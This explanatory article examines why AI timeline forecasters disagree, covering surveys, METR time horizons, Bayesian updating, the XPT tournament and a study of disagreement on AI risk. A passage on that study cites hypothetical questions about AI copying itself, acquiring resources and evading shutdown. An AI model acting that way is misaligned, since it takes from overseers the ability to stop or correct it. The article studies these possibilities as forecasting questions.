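# Why AI Forecasters Disagree About Timelines, and What Their Revisions Show

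## What a timeline forecast says and how a prior shapes it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Published timelines differ widely. In September 2026 the research group AI Impacts released its fourth survey of people who publish at the leading machine-learning venues. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published its own forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI to become capable of taking over AI research during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all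 white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Researchers produce such dates in several ways. Some poll specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, reports on a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. Others run prediction markets, or build models that extrapolate computing power and investment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, placed the central estimates from markets and compute-based models in the 2030s as of early 2026. The dates matter because they help estimate how long developers and governments have to make the technology safe.

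Part of the gap between 2042 and 2027 comes from who answered and from the questions, since the two groups were forecasting different events. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024, almost two years before the AI Futures Project posted its update. AI Impacts also suspects that it under-sampled researchers at the frontier companies, who publish less and less at the venues it used to find people to invite. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

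### Milestones

A timeline, properly stated, is a probability distribution over dates for one defined milestone. These milestones recur in the forecasts:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans |
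| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AI Impacts uses the terms HLMI and FAOL. The AI Futures Project uses the other three, and its older AI 2027 model used the superhuman coder (SC), a coding milestone somewhat stronger than AC. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, has no agreed meaning. The AI Futures Project treats it as TED-AI, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* takes it to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at human level or above. That is a lower bar than TED-AI,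 which means beating the top experts at nearly everything, so two people who both say "AGI by 2032" may be predicting different things.

The AI Impacts survey shows how much a forecast date can depend on a definition. In the latest round, the 50% dates were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL), a gap of 56 years. In the 2023 round they were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. Such gaps seem odd, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should not need another half-century to be capable of every occupation. AI Impacts asked when people could build such machines, not when employers would install them, so the gap should not reflect the time needed for economic deployment, as the review suggests. AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and the phrasing of the questions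 account for some of it. Many respondents probably did not base both answers on a single worked-out view.

AI Impacts asks its questions in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents name the year by which a milestone has a given chance of arriving. In the fixed-years form, they estimate the chance that it will arrive by a given year. Someone with a settled probability distribution over arrival dates would give consistent answers to both.

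One forecaster can have a shorter timeline than another for one milestone and a longer timeline for a different one. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier AI Futures Project post, compared forecasts with Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, and had a shorter timeline to AC but a longer one to TED-AI. Forecasts can be compared fairly when they are for the same milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, which discusses the same November 2026 update, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and his colleagues think it likely. They do disagree, but by much less than the dates 2042 and 2027 suggest.

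### Median, mode and the long right tail

A milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late or never. The distribution of arrival dates is therefore concentrated in the near years, with a long tail to the right. The AI Futures Project, answering a reader, gave another reason for the tail. Computing power and the research workforce are projected to grow more slowly in later years, so the probability that remains after the near years is spread thinly over many later ones.

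Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster holds this (invented) distribution:

| Period | Probability of arrival | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 18% (1.2% a year) | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single likeliest year, is 2027. The median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, falls in late 2030. Both describe the same belief, and the forecaster who holds it thinks it 82% likely that nothing will happen in 2027. (An average date is no help here. If "never" has any probability at all, the average does not exist.)

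If 2027 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecaster has to rescale the remaining 82% of the probability to 100%. The new median falls in late 2032, two years later than the old one, although only one year has passed. A median that moves later is therefore not by itself a sign that the forecaster made a mistake.

The distinction mattered when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, because anyone who took the title for Daniel Kokotajlo's median was off by a year. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had already moved his median to 2028, but 2027 was still his most likely year and the scenario kept to it, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time.

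### The time horizon

Many of these forecasts rely on a measurement by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR wanted a scale that would remain useful after models had mastered ordinary benchmarks, so it chose the time humans need to complete a task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR built the scale. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single-step jobs that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. It timed human experts on each task, then ran AI models on the same tasks.

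For each model METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Solving for 80% success gives the shorter 80% horizon, $h\cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}$. If $\beta=0.6$, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of $h$.

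*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures are lengths of human work, not how long the AI runs. The error bars on the last figure ranged from 5 to 66 hours because Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could help set an upper bound.

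The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR scored them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The tasks in its two harder sets averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Forecasters have long disputed how far the trend carries over to messier work, and their answers depend a good deal on what they already believed.

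### How the same evidence moves two people

A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that person should hold afterwards, the posterior. It is simplest in odds. For a hypothesis $H$, its negation $\bar H$ and evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\bar H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \bar H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}$$

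The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds times that ratio.

Let $H$ be "the milestone arrives soon", and suppose some result is four times as likely if $H$ is true as if it is false. A forecaster who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, and ends at 80%. Another who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, moves to 4 to 19, and ends at about 17%. Both saw the same result and agreed on how strongly it favored $H$, yet the gap between their probabilities grew from 45 to 63 percentage points. In log-odds, the gap stayed at $\ln 19\approx 2.94$ because each forecaster added the same amount, $\ln 4$.

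More results of the same strength would eventually bring the percentages together:

| Results seen | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 1 | 80% | 17% | 63 |
| 2 | 94% | 46% | 48 |
| 3 | 98% | 77% | 21 |

The table assumes that the results are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, but in AI they often are not. One strong new model can raise a benchmark score, a company's revenue and its engineers' reports of how fast they work. A forecaster who multiplies in a factor of four for each result then counts the same event three times.

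Forecasters who agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis will move in the same direction when there are two hypotheses, but they may move in opposite directions when there are three. Suppose progress may be fast, medium or slow, with the milestone arriving in 2028, 2033 or 2050 respectively. Forecasters then see a year of solid but unspectacular results. The probability of such a year is 0.2 if progress is fast, because more should have happened, 0.6 if it is medium and 0.1 if it is slow. Each forecaster multiplies their prior for each hypothesis by the corresponding likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

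| | Fast (2028) | Medium (2033) | Slow (2050) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A, before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2028 |
| Forecaster A, after | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 2033 |
| Forecaster B, before | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 2050 |
| Forecaster B, after | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2033 |

Forecasters A and B updated on the same piece of evidence with the same likelihoods, but A's timeline lengthened by five years and B's shortened by seventeen. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the evidence moved the forecast date later or that it moved the date earlier. The two forecasts now have the same median, but B still gives the slow world ten times the probability that A does.

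The two forecasters will also disagree about how strongly the year's results count for "fast" against "not fast". "Not fast" combines medium and slow, and each forecaster weights those two by their own prior. A puts most of the weight on medium, which predicted the results well, so A's likelihood ratio is about 0.42, which is substantial evidence against fast. B puts most of the weight on slow, which predicted them badly, so B's ratio is about 0.86, which is only weak evidence against fast. An argument over how much a benchmark result matters can therefore be an argument about priors, even when both sides sincerely believe it is about the benchmark.

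### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people must assign the same probability to an event if two conditions hold. First, they share a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either had any private information. Second, their posteriors for the event, the probabilities they hold after seeing their evidence, are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's number, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and never tell each other what it was.

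The proof starts from each person's information, which sorts the possible states of the world into cells. A person can tell which cell contains the true state but can't distinguish between states within that cell. If the posteriors are common knowledge, then some set of states $M$ contains the true state and is made up of whole cells from each person's sorting. The first person's posterior is $p$ in every one of their cells inside $M$, so averaging over those cells gives $p$ as the probability of the event given $M$. The same reasoning with the second person's cells gives $q$. Both averages are the probability of the event given $M$ under the shared prior, so $p=q$. If the two people had different priors, the averages would be two different quantities, and this last step would fail.

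The numbers are roughly common knowledge among some forecasters, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, who publish theirs side by side, but not among the 1,580 people whose answers AI Impacts analysed, who never learned what the others had written.

Forecasters almost never share a common prior. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI dates back several years. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060, though both were following the same field. By January 2026, after long collaboration and a jointly built model, their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. The gap had shrunk from 31 years to about four, which is roughly what should happen when people with different priors share evidence.

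Aumann's theorem also assumes that people have exact probabilities and update them without error. The commenter who had compared AC and TED-AI dates with Lifland's initially placed themselves between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at the numbers more closely, they withdrew the comparison and said their views were not very stable on reflection. Many other forecasters probably have similarly unstable views but have not checked.

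### Where a prior gets into a forecast

In practice, prior beliefs enter a forecast through several separate choices, and two forecasters can disagree about any of them. Nobody writes down a full prior over the future of AI and multiplies it by likelihoods.

A forecaster first chooses a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar. Second Thoughts gives the example of manufactured goods, whose costs fall predictably as production grows, but at different rates: transistors and solar panels get cheaper faster than wind turbines. Someone who expects AI's other abilities to improve as fast as its coding ability assumes that one rate holds for all of them. Someone who has wind turbines in mind expects the rest of the economy to lag, and results on METR's software tasks can't show which of them is right.

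A forecast also depends on the structure of the model. Suppose the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 next doubles in four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), ten doublings take 26 months. Twenty doublings take 80 months in the first case and 35 in the second. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the first doubling or two, so recent data give forecasters who start with different curves little reason to converge. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree on this point and that it can lead to vastly different predictions.

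Parameter values can cause as much disagreement, even when forecasters agree on a model's structure. To turn a time horizon into a date for an Automated Coder (AC), a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an AC needs. A horizon of a bit over a working month is four doublings from 12 hours, which takes 16 months at a steady four months per doubling. A horizon of about six working years is ten doublings, or 40 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters have to use judgment when data cannot settle a parameter, so the group's main tool, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gives different dates with Kokotajlo's settings than with Lifland's.

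Forecasters also differ in how much they trust a model's output, so two people can draw different dates from the same model. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the model output, which is the date the chosen parameters produce, from the all-things-considered forecast, which is what a person believes after allowing for what the model leaves out. In April 2025, two versions of the AI 2027 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland, who had helped build them, put his own median at 2030 because he thought the framework might be confused or missing factors, and his other rules of thumb mostly pointed to later dates.

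Trust in sources may be the hardest of these to see from outside. In 2021 Lifland was discounting short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI and AI safety tend to be biased toward them or selected for holding them. Such a rule discounts nearly every argument for an early date in advance. Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint in November 2026. Many people had shortened their timelines when METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic, and he asked why they had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. Someone who already believed the companies had much less to learn from that report than someone who had dismissed their statements as marketing, so the two could read it the same way and still revise by very different amounts.

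## Superforecasters and AI experts in a forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people argued online for four months over forecasting questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-run questions in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, some on AI, some on other dangers such as nuclear weapons or pandemics, and some on existential risk in general, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from a collapse.

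### How the teams worked and what earned a reward

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated the questions again before submitting new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Each team also wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts.

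For questions about distant dates such as 2100, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for the method on topics where the outcome comes too late to score. The hope is that someone trying to guess a careful group's answer will do best by working out the right answer. But if the group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting that mistake. The organizers also gave prizes for good written rationales, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

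According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill into good shared predictions. That didn't happen in most risk categories.

### The AGI forecasts

Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with the institute, gives the group medians on two questions about advanced AI:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
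|---|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The other question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, without defining AGI.

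The groups mostly agreed that AGI would probably come this century. They disagreed about the next few decades, and the experts were more than twice as confident as the superforecasters that it would come by 2050. The last column is weak evidence on its own because only nine AI experts answered the first question and only five answered the second.

Those small numbers matter even more for the spread of opinion. On the Bostrom question, the standard deviation of superforecasters' estimates fell by about 42% during the tournament, while that of AI experts rose by about 207%. On the date of advanced AI, it fell by 38% for superforecasters and rose by 35% for AI experts. It is reasonable to conclude that debate brought the 27 to 34 superforecasters who answered closer together. The rise among AI experts is weak evidence that debate drove them apart, because in a group of five, one person can produce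 the whole effect. For example, if five invented forecasts are 40, 45, 46, 50 and 55%, and only the lowest changes, dropping to 11%, the standard deviation rises by about 210% and the median stays at 46%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and AI experts did not materially change each other's views. Any agreement the superforecasters reached was with one another. The paper also found that the forecasters who believed most strongly in AI risk gave extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones.

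The wording of the questions made as much difference as group membership. After the tournament, the institute surveyed participants again, without incentives or teamwork. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070, and AI experts gave it 20%. By contrast, the superforecasters' median date for a system that passes four tests was 2060.

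Some of the survey answers contradict each other. Superforecasters put the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year at 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although any such growth by 2070 would also count for 2100. The AI experts were more inconsistent, with 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Hadshar notes that the 2070 question used the term "transformative AI", defined as growth of that size. Evidently many people responded to the term and overlooked its definition.

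The institute also put some of the superforecasters' answers into Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will be attainable. The model had given a 46% chance by 2050 with Cotra's own inputs in 2020. It gave about 20% with the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's estimate of the computing power required unchanged. Most of the disagreement remained even with a shared model, because the two sides disagreed about its inputs.

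### A smaller study of why nobody moved

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments about AI, or that the experts had not made them well enough. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

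The study's central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The answers to that question don't show when forecasters expect AGI, because someone who expects it in 2030 may be less worried about it than someone who expects it in 2090. Only some of the study's answers are therefore relevant to when AI will arrive.

The institute recruited 11 "skeptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and expected them to put the chance above 10%. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position. The skeptics read a set of essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended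 question-and-answer sessions with specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, so much of the fall had little to do with the skeptics.

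### How the study scored a crux

In this study, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidates. The staff turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all of these questions were due to resolve by 2030.

The study scored each question in two ways. One score, value of information, measures how far a person expects the answer to move their own forecast. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if it did not, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. By the study's standards, this is a fairly good question for Alice.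 A question about a dramatic but very unlikely event gets a low score, as does a question about a likely event that would not change her forecast.

The value of discrimination measures how far two people expect an answer to bring them together. In percentage points, the gap they should expect afterwards is

$$p\,G_{\text{yes}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{no}}$$

where $G_{\text{yes}}$ and $G_{\text{no}}$ are the gaps after each answer and $p$ is a compromise between their two probabilities of a yes (the geometric mean of their odds).

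By the median of that score across pairs, the best near-term question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The study illustrates it with a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both aliases), who started 22.7 points apart:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
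|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, before | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is about 22%, so the formula gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they score disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then convert the percentage back into points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement remains. A yes would move the two further apart, and they expect to end up closer only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

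The 5% figure has two limitations. It is for a median pair, and the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement for another pair. It also covers only one question at a time. Nobody forecast how they would react to several surprises together, so the study doesn't show how much the gap might narrow after everything that happens by 2030.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median risk if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than where they had started.

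### What the study says about timelines

Both groups expected "powerful AI", defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100. The concerned group's median probability was 88% and the skeptics' was 90%, which suggests that the skeptics did not expect AI to stall.

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The question is about power, so two people who expect the same AI in the same year could answer it very differently. The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting a delay. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Physical abilities might lag behind cognitive ones. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, which the median skeptic thought about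 20% likely and the median concerned participant 4%.

The two camps disagreed most about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest forecast from a skeptic, 11.2%, was below the lowest from a concerned participant, 15%. Both camps were also divided over what such growth would mean. Of the 22 participants, ten would be more worried if it happened, eight would be less worried, and four would be neither.

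The groups came closest when the study asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Here are the median chances that AI causes at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

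The rows are medians of separate answers, so they need not add up. The two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 200, but the gap narrows to 40% against 30% when the question includes later and less severe outcomes. Much of the dispute was about when things would go wrong and how badly, and less about whether they would.

The skeptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group to some near-term advances in AI. On the study's question about AI coding by 2030, the skeptics gave 70% and the concerned group 65%. On solving novel mathematics problems, the skeptics gave 20% and the concerned group 10%. The concerned group gave higher probabilities on questions about AI speeding up its own progress. For example, it gave 15%, and the skeptics 2%, to a hundredfold fall within a single month in the computing power needed to match the best performance in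 a major AI domain. These forecasts suggest that seeing AI write software, as both groups expected, would provide little evidence about which group was right.

### Testing the explanations

Simple misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side had given for its own view. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding may take longer than eight weeks, but the skeptics had already spent two working weeks on the problem.

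Participants' written arguments are consistent with the two groups using different reference classes. Skeptics started from the history of technology, in which adoption is slow and forecasts of upheaval usually fail. Concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which was bad for large mammals on most continents. In an interview summarized in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, similarly said that skeptics tend to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while concerned experts tend to expect more abrupt shifts. This describes how people argued but doesn't show that the reference classes caused the disagreement, because people may choose the comparison that suits a conclusion they already hold.

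There is better evidence that the groups trusted different kinds of argument. Both groups gave the same 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) that most people who had thought carefully about it believed should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1%. The skeptics could have gone lower, since a collapse in AI investment would have halved their median to 0.05%. But a panel chosen by the concerned side would have decided whether the solution counted, so some of the skeptics' indifference may have been distrust of the judges. Of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

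Different long-run expectations account for a lot of the gap on risk, as the thousand-year table suggests. They explain less of the gap on timelines, since saying that skeptics forecast a late date for AI dominance because they expect AI to take a long time only restates the disagreement.

Selection effects are harder to dismiss. The institute picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure the gap between a typical superforecaster and a typical AI researcher. Experts who work on AI risk have also usually chosen that work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts that also asked about risk rather than timelines, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Either learning about these ideas makes people more concerned, or people who are already concerned seek them out.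 The skeptics' median forecast barely moved over their 80 hours on the project, which is some evidence against the first explanation. But they had been selected for their doubts, and people who had never thought about the subject might react differently.

### How the short-run questions turned out

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

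| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the experts came closer every time. Of the questions here, the Olympiad question is the closest to a timeline forecast that can now be checked. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025, three years after the forecasts were made, so the median forecasts were about five and ten years too late.

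The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, which is some reason to trust the experts more. Better language models drove all four results, so they may amount to a single surprise, in which case the evidence favors the experts by closer to 3 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, which would be overwhelming evidence.

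The climate questions give another reason for caution, because some of the experts' advantage on AI may come from a general optimism about their own subject. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Climate experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

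Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

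### Does the skill carry over to AGI dates?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that close quickly. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and Rosenberg and colleagues say that most evidence on such forecasting concerns geopolitics up to two years ahead. Questions about when AGI will arrive look further ahead and are more technical, and the answer may depend on something that has never happened before. The argument for still consulting superforecasters is that their habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened, apply across subjects, and that they may be less prone to groupthink than people who work in the field.

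Those habits have twice led superforecasters to underestimate AI progress. The XPT result matches what the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found in a forecasting contest on benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most in that contest, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

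Forecasts of AI benchmarks aren't always bad, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median predictions with the results on five benchmarks related to AI research. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved). It was too low on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills (62% predicted, 82% achieved), and too high on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software (88% predicted, 80.9% achieved). These forecasts looked about a year ahead, which is easier than looking three years ahead, but they did not consistently underestimate progress as those in the earlier contests did.

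Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would not settle the main dispute about timelines. Skeptics in the 2023 study thought the last few tasks would hold AI back for a long time, and a high MMLU score is little evidence either way. The institute found no direct link between short-run accuracy and long-run views. The most accurate quarter of XPT participants held much the same range of views on risk in 2100 as the least accurate quarter. That analysis covered risk, not AGI dates, so it doesn't rule out a link with timelines, but it provides no evidence that the best short-run forecasters agree about the long run.

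One remedy is to keep asking the same people, and the institute has since set up a standing panel of specialists and forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The one-off tournament recorded people's views as of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, while a panel can also show who revises after a surprise and by how much.

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, that would be substantial evidence in favor of the experts, who gave it nine times the probability. If he hasn't, the evidence would favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.09 (99% to 91%), and hardly anyone would have reason to switch sides.

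## Three forecasters who debated in 2023 and stayed decades apart

*AI Timelines* (2023) records a three-hour written debate about AI timelines, held in November 2023 between three people who knew each other's work well: Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI. The moderator, Habryka, asked them when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2037 and 2065.

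Unlike the two camps in the forecasting tournament, these three had a model in common, which Cotra had built in 2020. Kokotajlo thought a later version was the best available, and Erdil said that if he fully believed it, he would roughly agree with Cotra about remote jobs.

### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, set out the model that the Forecasting Research Institute later ran with superforecasters' inputs. Cotra compared the computation needed to train "transformative AI" with the growing amount available to developers. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

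Nobody knew the amount needed, so Cotra took guesses from biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and asked how much training an AI would need for tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Another added up the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history. Cotra took a weighted average of these. The amount available depends on what companies will spend, how much computing a dollar buys and how efficiently algorithms use it. Multiplied together, these give effective compute. If it grows by a factor $g$ each year, and an AI needs $R$ times what developers have now, the wait in years is

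$$T=\frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

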